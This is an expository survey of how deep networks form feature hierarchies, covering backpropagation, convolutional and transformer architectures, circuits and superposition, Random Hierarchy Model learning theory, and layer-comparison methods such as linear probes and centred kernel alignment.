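# Feature hierarchies in deep networks and methods for tracing learned features

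## What layers, features and circuits are

A deep neural network is a mathematical function made up of many simple steps, called layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers and computes a new list from it. In an image classifier, the first list holds the pixel values and the last holds one score for each category. The lists in between form the network's internal description of the picture. Training produces this description without anyone specifying it. A computer adjusts millions of numerical settings, called weights, until the network's outputs come close to a set of known answers.

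Reviews of the field usually describe a deep network as a hierarchy in which early layers respond to edges, middle layers to parts of things and late layers to whole objects. Mechanistic interpretability, which tries to work out the computation inside trained networks, needs a more exact account. Researchers want to identify the particular properties of the input that a network represents and show how the network computes each of them from earlier ones. They could fail to do this even for a network that fits the hierarchy fairly well.

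### Layers, loss and backpropagation

A layer is made of units, or artificial neurons. A unit multiplies each output of the layer below by a weight, adds up the products and passes the sum through a non-linear function. As of 2015, the most popular such function was the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, f(z) = max(0, z), which keeps positive sums and turns negative ones into zero (LeCun, Bengio and Hinton, *Nature*, 2015). Without a non-linear function, a stack of layers could compute only what a single layer of weighted sums can. The outputs of a layer's units for a given input are called its activations.

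Training requires a loss, a single number that measures how far the network's output is from the desired output. For an output y and a target t, the loss could be ½(y − t)². Backpropagation calculates how the loss would change if any one weight changed slightly. It applies the chain rule of calculus layer by layer, from the output backwards.

A network with one input, one hidden unit and one output can illustrate the steps. The input is 2, the first weight is 0.5 and the second weight is 3, so the hidden unit outputs 1 and the network outputs 3. If the target is 1, the loss is ½(3 − 1)² = 2. The loss changes with the output at a rate of 3 − 1 = 2. The second weight multiplies a hidden activation of 1, so its gradient is 2 × 1 = 2. The loss changes with the hidden activation at a rate of 2 × 3 = 6, and the first weight multiplies an input of 2, so its gradient is 6 × 2 = 12. Subtracting a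 hundredth of each gradient from its weight changes the weights to 0.38 and 2.98 and lowers the loss from 2 to about 0.8. Real training repeats this with small random batches of examples, a procedure called stochastic gradient descent, until the average loss stops falling.

The hidden unit has no target of its own. The factor of 3 in its gradient is the later weight, so the correction to an early layer depends on what the later layers currently do with its output. Changing all the layers together to reduce one number at the end is called end-to-end training.

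### From edges to objects

Before deep learning, engineers designed feature extractors by hand and trained only a simple classifier on top. LeCun and colleagues use the Samoyed, a white dog that looks like a wolf, to explain why the extractor was the hard part. Two photographs of Samoyeds in different poses and places may have little in common pixel by pixel, while a Samoyed and a white wolf in the same pose against similar backgrounds may look almost alike. A linear classifier working on raw pixels can only divide the space of inputs in two with a flat boundary, so it cannot group the two dogs together and separate them from the wolf. It needs a representation that is sensitive to the small differences between Samoyeds and wolves but not to pose, lighting or background.

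They propose that each layer in a deep stack improves the representation on both counts. In images, the first layer detects edges at particular orientations and positions. The next detects arrangements of edges, which they call motifs, and tolerates small shifts in where the edges lie. A further layer may combine motifs into parts of familiar objects, and later layers would detect objects as combinations of parts. Higher layers also amplify whatever helps to tell the categories apart and suppress the rest. A general-purpose learning procedure produces all of these features, without engineers specifying them. They also connect this hierarchy to the data, since many natural signals are built up from smaller pieces. Speech and text, for example, build from sounds through syllables and words to sentences.

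The review's wording is more tentative for later layers. It uses "typically" for the first two layers, "may" for the third and "would" for the later ones. That seems about right for 2015, since edge detectors in the first layer were already familiar, while the description of the upper layers was closer to a reasonable expectation. In *Deep Learning for AI*, Bengio, LeCun and Hinton (2021) still presented the core of the account as a belief, namely that deep networks do well because they combine the features of one layer in many different ways to make more abstract features in the next.

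Which features help to tell the categories apart also depends on the task. Fur texture is useful to a network that must separate dog breeds, but a network that only separates dogs from cars could do without it. The feature hierarchy therefore depends on the loss and the dataset, and no single hierarchy is required of every network.

### Convolutional networks

The 2015 account is mainly about convolutional networks, whose designers borrowed from research on the visual cortex. A unit in a convolutional layer has a small grid of weights, often 3×3 positions, that spans all the channels of the layer below. The network slides this grid over the image and computes a weighted sum at every position with the same weights. The result is a feature map, or channel, which records how strongly one pattern appears at each place. Below, a "unit" of a convolutional network means a whole channel.

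LeCun and colleagues give two reasons for the design. Neighbouring pixels tend to have related values and form distinctive local patterns, which local connections are good at detecting. A pattern that can appear in one part of an image can also appear in any other, so it makes sense to use the same weights everywhere. Because the weights are shared, a shift in the image produces a matching shift in the feature map, at least away from the borders, a property called equivariance. Pooling layers then discard some of the information about position. A typical pooling layer keeps only the largest value in each small patch of a feature map, so the pooled value does not change if the pattern moves by a pixel within the patch. This gives a limited invariance to small shifts.

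A unit's receptive field is the region of the image that can influence it. With 3×3 filters that move one pixel at a time, each layer adds one pixel on every side, so one layer covers 3×3 pixels, two cover 5×5 and three cover 7×7. At this stride, L layers with filters of width k cover 1 + L(k − 1) pixels across. Simonyan and Zisserman (2014), in *Very Deep Convolutional Networks for Large-Scale Image Recognition*, used this to argue for stacks of small filters. If every layer has C channels, three 3×3 layers need 27C² weights, while one 7×7 layer with the same receptive field needs 49C². The stack also applies three non-linearities instead of one. In a similar comparison, they replaced each pair of 3×3 layers in one of their networks with a single 5×5 layer, and the error rate of its top-ranked label rose by 7%.

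Pooling makes receptive fields grow faster. After one pooling layer that halves the resolution, neighboring positions in the feature map are two pixels apart in the image, and after a second they are four pixels apart. In the 16-layer network of Simonyan and Zisserman, the last convolutional layer has a receptive field 196 pixels wide, in an image 224 pixels wide.

These figures are upper limits. Pixels outside a unit's receptive field cannot affect it, and those inside affect it to different degrees. *Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (2017) reports that influence falls off from the centre roughly in a bell curve, so the area with a noticeable effect is only a fraction of the theoretical receptive field.

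A unit that depends on only 7×7 pixels can detect a short edge but not a dog, whatever the training data. Part of the progression from small patterns to large ones therefore comes from the architecture rather than from training, and would also appear in a convolutional network with random weights. The size of the image region that late units depend on does not determine what they compute from it. They could combine parts into objects or collect evidence about texture from all over the image, and only measurements on trained networks can show which they do.

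### Transformers

*Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani et al., 2017) introduced the transformer for machine translation, and most language models now use some form of it. A transformer processes tokens in parallel. For text, a token is a word or a piece of a word. The transformer first turns each token into a vector (512 numbers in the original base version). It then adds a second vector that encodes the token's position, because later operations would otherwise ignore word order.

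Each layer then contains two kinds of block. The attention block moves information between tokens. From each token's vector it computes, with learned linear maps, a query, a key and a value. To update one token, it takes the dot product of that token's query with the key of every token, divides by √d (where d is the length of the key) and uses the softmax function to turn the results into positive weights that sum to 1. The token receives the average of all the values under these weights. For all tokens at once, with the queries, keys and values stacked in matrices Q, K and V:

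Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V

Several such operations, or heads, run in parallel with different learned maps. The original base model had eight in each attention block. In a model that predicts the next token, a mask gives later tokens a weight of zero, so no token can use information from those after it.

The other block is a multilayer perceptron, or MLP, a small network that has one hidden layer and processes each token separately. In the original base model, it expands the 512 numbers to 2,048, applies a ReLU and maps the result back to 512. Vaswani and colleagues describe this as equivalent to two convolutions with filters one position wide.

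The model adds each block's output to the token's vector. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) centres its analysis of transformers on this running sum, called the residual stream. Every block reads from the stream, so a late block can use what an early one added without the blocks in between having to pass it on. In designs that normalise the vector only on its way into a block, the final state of the stream is exactly the starting vector plus the outputs of all the blocks, which makes it possible to ask how much each block contributed. The plain sum does not quite hold in the 2017 design, which normalised after each addition.

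Transformers also work on images. In *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words*, Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues (2020) cut an image of height H and width W into square patches P pixels wide, which gives N = HW/P² tokens. A 224×224 image with 16×16 patches becomes 196 tokens. They then add a class token, which doesn't correspond to any part of the image. It starts as a learned vector and gathers information from the patches through attention. The classifier uses only the final state of this token to predict the image's class.

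Very little in a vision transformer forces features to progress from small to large. A single attention layer connects every position with every other, whereas ordinary convolutions with filters of width k need roughly n/k layers to connect n positions. A patch in one corner can therefore affect a patch in the opposite corner from the first layer on, and the receptive-field arithmetic of convolutional networks doesn't apply. Dosovitskiy and colleagues note that only the MLP layers are local and translation-equivariant, and that the model must learn the spatial relations between patches from data. When trained only on the 1.3 million images of ImageNet, without strong regularisation, their models were a few percentage points less accurate than convolutional networks of similar size. After training on about 300 million images, the largest reached 88.55% accuracy on ImageNet, against 87.54%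 for a large convolutional network trained on the same collection. So with enough data, a network can classify images very well without built-in locality. If such a network also has edge-like features early and object-like features late, that is better evidence for a learned hierarchy than the same finding in a convolutional network.

In a transformer, how strongly one token affects another through attention depends on queries and keys, which the model computes for each input. The connections between units in a convolutional network, by contrast, have weights that stay fixed after training.

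### Features, circuits and universality

The language researchers now use to discuss the insides of both architectures owes much to *Zoom In*, an essay on convolutional networks. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) had spent a long time studying the units of InceptionV1, an image classifier, and the essay makes three claims about neural networks in general.

"Zoom In: An Introduction to Circuits" proposes that features are the fundamental units of a network and that they correspond to directions. A feature here is a property of the input that the network represents, such as the presence of a curve or a floppy ear. If a layer has n units, its activations for one input form a point in n-dimensional space, and a direction in that space is a fixed weighted combination of units. The value of a feature with direction v, given activations a, is the dot product v·a. A direction may coincide with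 a single unit, and the essay mostly treats it that way, but it can also combine several units.

They also claim that weights connect features and that people can study and understand these connections. A circuit is a set of features together with the weighted connections between them. For a feature with direction u in one layer and a feature with direction v in the next, the strength of the connection is v·(Wu), where W is the matrix of weights between the layers. In a convolutional network, this strength is a small grid of numbers, one for each relative position. One unit in InceptionV1 responds to cars, and its incoming weights favour windows in the upper part of its receptive field and wheels in the lower part. As in the hierarchy described in 2015, parts combine into an object, but this description is about particular weights and can be tested against them.

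The remaining claim, universality, is that similar features and circuits form in different models and on different tasks. The essay acknowledges that this claim has the least support. It reports a couple of low-level features, including curve detectors, in several image classifiers, and calls this evidence anecdotal.

Olah and colleagues call all three claims "deliberately speculative" and compare them with the three claims Theodor Schwann made about cells in 1839. Two of Schwann's claims survive in modern biology, and the other was badly wrong. Other researchers doubted even the claim about features. Some had argued that image classifiers rely mostly on texture or on patterns too faint for people to notice, and that units that seem to detect objects may only respond to something that tends to occur with those objects. Olah and colleagues concede that the field lacked clear language to distinguish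 an object detector from a texture detector that correlates highly with an object.

The most awkward evidence comes from the essay itself, which describes a unit in InceptionV1 that responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs, with no apparent property common to all three. Such a unit is called polysemantic. If a unit with five unrelated meanings feeds into another with five, the single weight between them stands for 25 possible connections, so that weight can't be interpreted on its own.

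Olah and colleagues suspected that polysemantic units result from superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has units by giving the features overlapping directions. The car detector described above is a fairly pure unit, but the next layer spreads the car feature over several units that mainly respond to dogs.

For example, a layer of two units can represent three features whose directions are 120 degrees apart. When one feature is active at strength 1, projecting the layer's activity onto the three directions gives 1 for that feature and −0.5 for the other two. A ReLU would set the negative values to zero, so the next layer recovers the correct strengths. When two features are active together, the projection for each is only 0.5. This interference does little harm as long as the features rarely occur together, as with cars and dogs in photographs of single objects. Layers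 with many units can fit far more features, because the number of almost perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the number of units.

This makes it risky to infer a unit's role from what it responds to, so researchers also intervene on the network. In ablation, they remove an internal activation, for instance by setting it to zero, and see how the output changes. In activation patching, they run the network on one input but replace a chosen activation with its value from another input. Suppose the network is running on a dog picture, and replacing a single activation with its value from a cat picture switches the answer from "dog" to "cat". Then that activation carries something the later layers use, which a correlation between the unit and cats could not establish.

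### What the training loss leaves open

Even if the 2015 account is right and representations in trained networks become more abstract with depth, tracing a computation also requires separable features and interpretable connections. For work on one network to help with the next, some of these features and connections must also recur across models. The loss depends only on the output, so it contains no term for any of these properties.

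If every block of a trained transformer wrote its output to the residual stream through a rotation R and read from the stream through the inverse of R, the network would give the same output for every input and have the same loss, apart from some details of the normalisation. But each coordinate of the stream would now hold a mixture of what several coordinates held before. Training to reduce the loss therefore doesn't favour a version whose coordinates are separable features that make sense to a person. Inside a layer with ReLUs, most rotations would change the output because the ReLU acts on each unit separately, so single units there are more likely to be meaningful, though the unit for cats and cars shows that this is not guaranteed.

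The same goes for the connections. A few large weights that follow an obvious rule can produce the same correct output, and so the same loss, as thousands of small ones that happen to add up. Even for the units they understand best, Olah and colleagues report many smaller weights whose role they do not know. As for recurrence, LeCun and colleagues observe that large networks nearly always reach solutions of similar quality, meaning similar loss, whatever the random starting weights, but two such networks could still divide the computation among their units quite differently.

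Training may still produce clean features, legible circuits and common solutions. The structure of natural images, the limited number of units and the tendencies of gradient descent may all favor these properties, but only indirectly and perhaps only in some layers or architectures, so each property needs its own evidence. The properties also differ in importance. Olah and colleagues think the study of circuits could survive if universality proved false, but with narrower aims. Instead of cataloguing visual features that recur across models, researchers would have to pick a handful of networks that matter to society and hope that these do not change every year.

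## Theory of why deep networks learn hierarchies

The training loss does not directly reward a hierarchy of features, so networks that build one must do so because of the data, the architecture or the way gradient descent works. Theorists have studied this with artificial data whose hierarchy they know exactly. They can measure how many examples a network needs before it learns the hidden levels, and remove one factor at a time to see which ones matter.

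### Representing a function and learning it

Much of the older theory compares what deep and shallow networks can represent. If a function is a composition of simpler functions, a deep network can represent it with far fewer parameters than a shallow one, because it can compute an intermediate result once and reuse it in several later steps. *Provable Learning of Random Hierarchy Models and Hierarchical Shallow-to-Deep Chaining* (Ren, Dandi and colleagues, 2026) notes that most of these results compare networks of two and three layers. Matus Telgarsky's 2016 proof for much deeper networks relies on functions with extreme oscillations.

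Such results do not show that training will find the compact solution. A deep network can easily represent the parity function, which tells whether a string of bits contains an even or odd number of ones, by combining the bits in pairs, then the results in pairs, and so on. But gradient descent cannot learn parity efficiently from examples, because part of the string gives no information about the answer, even if only one bit is missing.

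Learning from examples also suffers from the curse of dimensionality. In a space of d dimensions, the distance between neighbouring examples shrinks only as P^(−1/d) when the number of examples P grows, so halving the distance takes 2^d times as many examples. *How Deep Neural Networks Learn Compositional Data* (Cagnetta, Petrini and colleagues, 2023) cites an estimate of about 50 for the effective dimension of ImageNet. At 50 dimensions, halving the distance would take about 10^15 times as many images. Networks learn to classify ImageNet with far less data than this, so the task must have some structure that makes it easier than a generic one.

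### The Random Hierarchy Model

Cagnetta and colleagues chose to study compositional structure, using a kind of grammar called the Random Hierarchy Model that generates strings of symbols from a class label. A rule replaces the label with s symbols. Further rules replace each of these with s symbols from the level below, and after L levels the result is a string of d = s^L visible symbols. Each level has its own vocabulary of v symbols. Each symbol has m rules, and the generator picks one at random every time the symbol occurs. The rules are also random, but the researchers draw them once and keep them fixed for the whole task.

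For an image, the label could be "dog", the next level could be a face, a body and a background, and the lowest level could be edges. The m rules for a symbol would be the m different ways the same part can look.

Here is a small grammar with three classes (A, B and C), three symbols per level, s = 2, L = 2 and m = 3:

| Symbol | Can expand into |
|---|---|
| A | xy, xz or yx |
| B | xx, yz or zy |
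| C | yy, zx or zz |
| x | 12, 31 or 33 |
| y | 11, 23 or 32 |
| z | 13, 21 or 22 |

To make an example of class A, the generator might pick xz, then 31 for x and 22 for z. The network receives the string 3122 and the label A, but not the intermediate symbols x and z. No two symbols share an expansion, so a pair such as 31 always has the same parent. The pairs 12, 31 and 33 are synonyms because swapping one for another changes the string but never its class.

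Each class here contains 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 strings, with one factor of 3 for each rule the generator applies. In general, the number is m^((d−1)/(s−1)), which grows exponentially with the length of the string.

### Finding synonyms by counting

A learner could solve the task from the bottom up if it knew which pairs were synonyms, and it can find this out by counting how often each pair occurs in each class. In the small grammar, x comes first in two of A's rules, one of B's and none of C's. If the classes are equally common, two thirds of the strings that begin with 31 belong to A and one third to B. Strings that begin with 12 or 33 divide in the same way, because the choice among x's three expansions does not depend on the label. Strings that begin with one of y's pairs divide equally among the classes. Of the strings that begin with one of z's pairs, one third belong to B and two thirds to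 C.

Sorting the nine possible pairs by these proportions gives three groups, which correspond to the hidden symbols. The learner can then replace each pair in a string with the name of its group, reducing four symbols to two. The second pair of a string carries no such signal in this grammar, but the same rules apply at both positions, so the learner can reuse the groups from the first. In a deeper grammar, the learner would repeat the procedure at each level until it reached the label.

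Counting takes more data when there are more levels between the visible symbols and the label, because each random choice of a rule weakens the connection between them. Cagnetta and colleagues estimate how much more. For a given class, the group of s symbols at a given position results from L choices among m rules, so there are m^L possible paths. These lead to mv different groups, so each group receives about m^L/(mv) paths. The signal comes from chance differences between groups, which therefore have a relative size of about 1/√(m^L/(mv)).

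The noise comes from the limited number of examples. With n_c classes and P training examples, about P/(n_c·m·v) examples have both a given class and a given group at a given position, so the sampling noise has a relative size of about 1/√(P/(n_c·m·v)). The two are equal when

P = n_c · m^L

and the vocabulary size v cancels out.

Their experiments agree with this estimate. They trained convolutional networks with L + 1 layers and measured how many training examples the networks needed to bring the test error below a tenth of the error from random guessing. This number followed n_c·m^L regardless of vocabulary size. Fully connected networks with more than L layers gave similar results.

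They also checked whether the networks group synonyms, as a learner that counts would. They swapped synonyms in the input and compared the resulting change in each layer's activations with the change between two unrelated inputs. The layers became insensitive to the swaps at about the training-set size at which the test error fell. Layers from the second on were insensitive to swaps at the lowest level, layers from the third on were also insensitive to swaps one level higher, and so on. This is close to what LeCun and colleagues proposed in 2015 using the example of Samoyeds, but here the depth at which a variation stops mattering can be matched to a known level of the hierarchy.

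### Deep against shallow

By contrast, when Cagnetta and colleagues trained networks with only one hidden layer on grammars that generate every possible string, the networks needed a number of examples proportional to the number of possible strings. Ren and colleagues summarise the resulting conjecture as saying that a deep network needs m^L examples, while a shallow one needs m^(s^L).

With m = 4, s = 2 and L = 3, strings are eight symbols long. Leaving out constants, the deep network needs 4³ = 64 examples and the shallow one needs 4⁸ = 65,536. If each level has four symbols, there are also 65,536 possible strings, so the shallow network would have to train on a fixed fraction of them. Adding one more level raises the requirements to 256 examples for the deep network and about 4.3 billion for the shallow one. In this case, the number of examples the deep network needs grows only as the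 square of the string length (8² = 64 and 16² = 256).

Constant factors matter in such small cases. With four classes, the measured law n_c·m^L gives 256 examples for three levels, rather than the 64 given by m^L alone. The claim about shallow networks also has less evidence, since the experiment with two-layer networks used strings of only four symbols.

Depth alone does not produce the advantage. Cagnetta and colleagues also trained deep networks in the lazy regime, where the features hardly move from their random starting values. These networks needed exponentially many examples even when their architecture matched the tree of the grammar. In another experiment, the researchers chose the rules so that every group of symbols was equally common in every class, which made counting the groups useless for identifying the class. A grammar in which A expands into xx or yy, and B into xy or yx,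 has this property and is a version of parity. Although the data were just as hierarchical as before, deep convolutional networks did little better than guessing, even after training on more than 90% of all possible strings. So a deep network seems to need both a hierarchy and a weak correlation between the label and the hierarchy's lowest parts.

### Proving it one layer at a time

In January 2026, Ren and colleagues proved the part of the conjecture about deep networks, while the part about shallow networks remains unproven. They showed that a deep convolutional network can learn such a grammar from roughly m^L examples, using a number of gradient steps that is polynomial in m^L and the other parameters of the grammar.

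The theorem assumes that the network is trained one layer at a time, rather than all layers together as usual. Training starts with the bottom layer, which learns to predict the label from only the first s symbols of each string. Each layer applies a fixed set of random non-linear functions to its input, and training adjusts only a linear map applied to the results. This makes each stage a ridge regression, a standard problem with a single best solution that gradient descent reaches easily. After training the bottom layer, the procedure freezes it, applies it to every group of s symbols in the string, and trains the next layer on the outputs in the same way.

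The best prediction from a single group of symbols is the probability of each label given that group. In the small grammar, the bottom layer's output for 12, 31 and 33 would approach (2/3, 1/3, 0) in all three cases. The layer gives synonyms nearly the same vector and other pairs a different one, so the next layer can use these vectors even though the bottom layer never recovers the symbol x itself.

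The proof shows that small errors in one layer do not grow from layer to layer, because the accuracy needed from a lower layer depends only logarithmically on the accuracy wanted from the layer above. The number of examples needed falls by a factor of m at each step up the hierarchy. For m = 4 and L = 3, the three stages need 64, 16 and 4 examples, up to a common factor, so the bottom layer, which is furthest from the label, needs most of the examples.

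The theorem assumes that the network's designer knows s and has built the layers to group the symbols accordingly. It also assumes that no group has two possible parents, that every possible group occurs reasonably often, and that the label probabilities of groups that are not synonyms differ by at least a certain amount. Ren and colleagues show that random rules very probably satisfy the last two conditions, at least when m, s and v grow slowly with the length of the string and the first symbol of each group is evenly distributed. They leave learners that must discover which symbols belong together for future work.

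They also draw a more general principle from the proof, called shallow-to-deep chaining. Training layer by layer should work if the final output correlates with the lower-level parts of the data, if a lower layer trained to fit the output does not absorb some of the higher-level structure, and if the features it learns are distinct enough for later layers to reuse. They consider these conditions sufficient but do not claim they are necessary. Without the correlation, a hierarchical function can remain hard to learn even for a deep network, and they cite lower bounds by Rupert Li and Elchanan Mossel (2025) to support this.

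### When higher layers correct lower ones

In the Random Hierarchy Model, a lower layer can finish learning before the higher layers have started. *Backward Feature Correction* (Allen-Zhu and Li, 2020) studies functions for which this fails. A lower layer trained on its own learns slightly wrong features, and training the higher layers together with it corrects them.

A toy calculation shows how this can happen. Suppose the target is t + 0.1t², for inputs t spread evenly between 0 and 1. The lower layer computes a feature wt, and the higher layer can add any multiple of its square. Trained alone, the lower layer partly compensates for the missing squared term by settling at w = 1.075 instead of 1. If w is then frozen, the higher layer can never fit the target exactly. If both layers train together, the higher layer fits the squared term and the gradient moves w back to 1.

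The correction is small here because the squared term is small. With t + t² as the target, the lower layer alone would settle at 1.75. Allen-Zhu and Li similarly assume that each level of the target contributes much less than the levels below it. They call this an information gap and prove that it keeps the corrections to lower features small. In networks trained on popular datasets, they also found that the corrections were local, although they had to reach back through many layers. They think this is one of the main reasons deep learning works in practice. They report that without the information gap, training fails to learn the hierarchy even if a hierarchical network generated the labels exactly, so this is another case where hierarchical functions are still hard to learn.

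End-to-end training can therefore find solutions that layer-by-layer training cannot. It also means that the lower features of an ordinary network depend partly on what the higher layers have learned, so the images' low-level statistics would not fully explain them. However, neither theory covers ordinary training. Ren and colleagues train one layer at a time, and they describe the algorithm analysed by Allen-Zhu and Li as highly specialised. They suggest combining the two approaches in future work.

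### Learning without backpropagation

If training layer by layer is enough for the Random Hierarchy Model, then learning it shouldn't require backpropagation through the whole network. The learning rule CLAPP can test this. Illing, Ventura and colleagues designed it as a model of learning in the cortex, where it is disputed whether backpropagation can occur (*Local plasticity rules can learn deep representations using self-supervised contrastive predictions*, 2020). Each layer has its own loss, which rewards predicting future activity, and no error signal travels down from the output. CLAPP learned layered representations of images, speech and video, with some loss of performance, which they attributed to the layer-wise training.

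In May 2026, Ariane Delrocq and colleagues reported that a version of CLAPP learns the Random Hierarchy Model with about as much data as backpropagation, on the order of m^L examples. Korchinski, Favero and Wyart (2026) note in *Learn from your own latents and not from tokens* that the grammar in that experiment generated every possible string, as the small grammar above does. All 81 strings of four symbols are then equally likely, so no part of a string helps to predict any other part, and a purely predictive rule has nothing to learn from. Delrocq and colleagues therefore added a signal indicating whether two inputs belonged to the same class. Their result shows that the hierarchy can be learned without backpropagation, but not that it can be learned without labels.

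When a grammar leaves some strings out, the inputs do contain information about the hidden symbols. Korchinski and colleagues ask how much data a network then needs if it predicts its own latents (the hidden symbols it has already worked out) instead of the raw symbols or the label. Each rule on the path through the tree between a group of symbols and the symbol or label it helps predict multiplies the number of examples needed by m. The path to the label has up to L rules. For a network that fills in masked symbols, the longest path has L + 1, because the network still predicts visible symbols from higher and higher levels. If the network instead predicts a hidden symbol from a nearby group at the same level, the path has three rules at every level, two up and one down, so the number of examples needed no longer depends on the tree's depth.

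The following table works this out for m = 4, s = 2 and eight symbols per level (and eight classes), leaving out constants and logarithmic factors:

| What the network predicts | Examples needed | L = 3 | L = 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class label | n_c·m^L | 512 | 32,768 |
| Masked visible symbols | v·m^(L+1) | 2,048 | 131,072 |
| Its own latents | v·m³ | 512 | 512 |

Predicting latents has no advantage over predicting labels when the hierarchy has three levels, but it has a large advantage when there are six. It still requires a few labelled examples at the end, on the order of v·m, to learn which top-level groups belong to which class.

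The result in the last row is a theorem only for a clustering algorithm, and it assumes that the groups are common enough and well separated. For neural networks, the evidence is experimental. Korchinski and colleagues built a stack of small modules, each of which predicts and clusters the outputs of the one below, and found that the number of examples needed grew as m to the power 2.9. They also tested data2vec, an existing method that trains a network to predict, from a partly masked input, the activations that a slowly updated copy of itself computes from the full input. Its exponent was 2.8, and both exponents are close to the predicted 3. The scaling stayed the same when they stopped gradients from passing between the modules of their own network, which again suggests that backpropagation through the whole stack is not essential for this kind of data.

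### How far the theory reaches

This theory depends on how closely natural data resembles such a grammar, and in some ways the resemblance is poor. The grammar's tree has a fixed shape, and its rules are neither recursive nor context-dependent. Changing one visible symbol can change the class, whereas a photograph of a dog still shows a dog after many of its pixels have changed. *How Deep Networks Learn Sparse and Hierarchical Data* makes the model sparse to explain why networks that are insensitive to smooth distortions of an image also tend to perform better.

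Some evidence suggests that the model captures something about real data. Cagnetta and colleagues applied their formula to CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. With three levels and between 5 and 15 rules per symbol, it predicts that a network needs about 1,000 to 30,000 images, comparable to what modern networks require. This is a weak test, because the range is wide and they chose these values because they seemed reasonable, without measuring them in the images. Favero (2025) reports a stronger test in *The Physics of Data and Tasks*. He used the same kind of grammar to study diffusion models, which generate data by removing noise step by step. The theory predicts an abrupt transition during this process, and he found it with both images and text. This supports the idea that natural data are compositional, though it doesn't show that they follow rules as tidy as the model's.

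A more important limit for interpretability is that proving a network learns each level of a hierarchy does not show that anyone could read that level from its units. In the small grammar, the bottom layer in the 2026 proof would have three outputs, one per class, with the values (2/3, 1/3, 0) for x, (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) for y and (0, 1/3, 2/3) for z. The first output is highest for x and the third is highest for z, but y has only a middle value on both. Its vector lies exactly halfway between the other two, so no direction gives y a higher value than both x and z. If features are directions, the layer has no feature for y, although the next layer can still use the information. Such exact alignment would be unlikely with many symbols and random rules, but the theorem only requires the vectors to be far enough apart.

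To explain data2vec, Korchinski and colleagues had to assume that the network represents the hidden symbols linearly, and their numerical checks supported this assumption. Because the hidden symbols in these grammars are known, researchers can compare what a method finds with the right answer, which they can't do for photographs.

Simon, Kunin and colleagues argue in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) that learning theory and interpretability should cooperate more closely. They propose a mathematical theory of training, called learning mechanics, that would predict measurable averages such as how performance improves with more data. They compare learning mechanics to physics and mechanistic interpretability to biology. In their view, interpretability is still largely qualitative and relies on assumptions that researchers seldom state precisely: that features are directions,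 that features and circuits sit in particular parts of a network, that each is active on only a small fraction of inputs, and that complex computations are built from simpler ones. A theory of training could show when these assumptions hold. Work on the Random Hierarchy Model has so far mostly addressed the last assumption, with little on where in a layer a feature sits or how rarely it is active.

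Simon and colleagues think theorists would benefit too. Interpretability researchers have found mechanisms that theorists then tried to explain, including induction heads, attention heads that help a language model continue a pattern from earlier in the text. Theory alone is also unlikely to reveal what a feature means, since nobody can write down a formula that distinguishes cats from dogs by their pixels. The paper is openly a case for optimism, and its list of open problems includes two of the gaps described above, a formal definition of a feature and a theory of natural data. They expect learning mechanics to solve both within the next decade.

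## Measuring how representations change from layer to layer

In the Random Hierarchy Model, Cagnetta and colleagues could match layers to levels of the hierarchy because they had defined the hierarchy themselves. Nobody has a list of such levels for photographs or English text. Many researchers therefore begin with coarser measurements of whole layers. They test what information they can read from a layer, how much it resembles other layers, and how the network's output changes when they remove it.

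The results bear on two views of depth. In the first, composition, later layers build new features out of earlier ones, as in the 2015 account. In the second, which is closer to refinement, many layers make small corrections to the same result. The output can improve steadily with depth in both cases, so steady improvement does not distinguish them.

### Linear probes

To train a linear probe, researchers freeze a network, run labelled inputs through it and record one layer's activations. They then fit a linear classifier that predicts the labels from those activations, and repeat this for the other layers. Raghu, Unterthiner and colleagues (2021) fitted such probes by regularised least squares in *Do Vision Transformers See Like Convolutional Neural Networks?*, using ten labelled images per ImageNet class.

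The probe is a linear classifier so that it cannot do much computation of its own. Suppose a layer has two units with values of 1 or −1, and the label depends on whether they agree. The layer fully determines the label, but no linear probe gets all four combinations right. If a unit in the next layer computes the product of the two, a probe there will be perfect. Rising probe accuracy therefore means that the network has made information that was already in the input easier to read.

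A probe cannot show that the network uses the information it decodes from a layer. For example, a probe may decode the brightness of the background even if no later computation depends on it. Only an intervention such as ablation or activation patching could show whether the network uses that information.

### Centred kernel alignment

Centred kernel alignment (CKA) compares two layers, which may differ in size or belong to different networks. Unlike a probe, it needs no labels and isn't limited to testing for one property at a time. Researchers run the same m inputs through both layers and collect the activations in two matrices, X and Y, with one row per input. For each layer, they take the dot product of the activations for every pair of inputs. This gives two m × m matrices, K = XXᵀ and L = YYᵀ, which show how similar each pair of inputs is in that layer.

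They then centre the tables, so that every row and column averages zero, and call the results K′ and L′. CKA is the cosine of the angle between the two tables, treated as long lists of numbers:

CKA = (K′ · L′) / (‖K′‖ ‖L′‖)

It ranges from 0 to 1. If the columns of X and Y each average zero, it equals ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖), where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of squared entries.

CKA does not depend on the overall scale of the activations or on how they are rotated. If one layer represents each feature with a single unit, and another is a rotation of it that spreads each feature across all the units, their CKA is exactly 1. CKA therefore cannot help determine whether individual units are meaningful.

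CKA can also miss a new feature if its values are small. For example, a network might process four pictures: a dog indoors, a dog outdoors, a cat indoors and a cat outdoors. One layer has a single unit, with the value 1 for dogs and −1 for cats. The next layer keeps this unit and adds another, with the value 1 for indoors and −1 for outdoors. The CKA between the two layers is 1/√2, or about 0.71. If the new unit's values were 0.1 and −0.1 instead, the CKA would be above 0.9999. The layers would look nearly identical, although later weights could easily amplify the weak feature and use it.

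### Vision transformers and convolutional networks

Raghu and colleagues compared four vision transformers with two ResNets, convolutional networks whose skip connections add a block's input to its output, much as the residual stream does in a transformer. They trained most of the models on the same collection of about 300 million images and plotted the CKA between every pair of layers as heat maps. The ResNets' maps showed distinct stages, with little similarity between early and late layers. The maps for the transformers were much more uniform, with fairly high similarity even between the lowest and highest layers.

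In one comparison of a ResNet and a transformer, the lower half of the ResNet's layers resembled roughly the lowest quarter of the transformer's, and the upper half resembled about the next third. The transformer's last layers had no close counterpart in the ResNet, probably because they mainly work on the class token.

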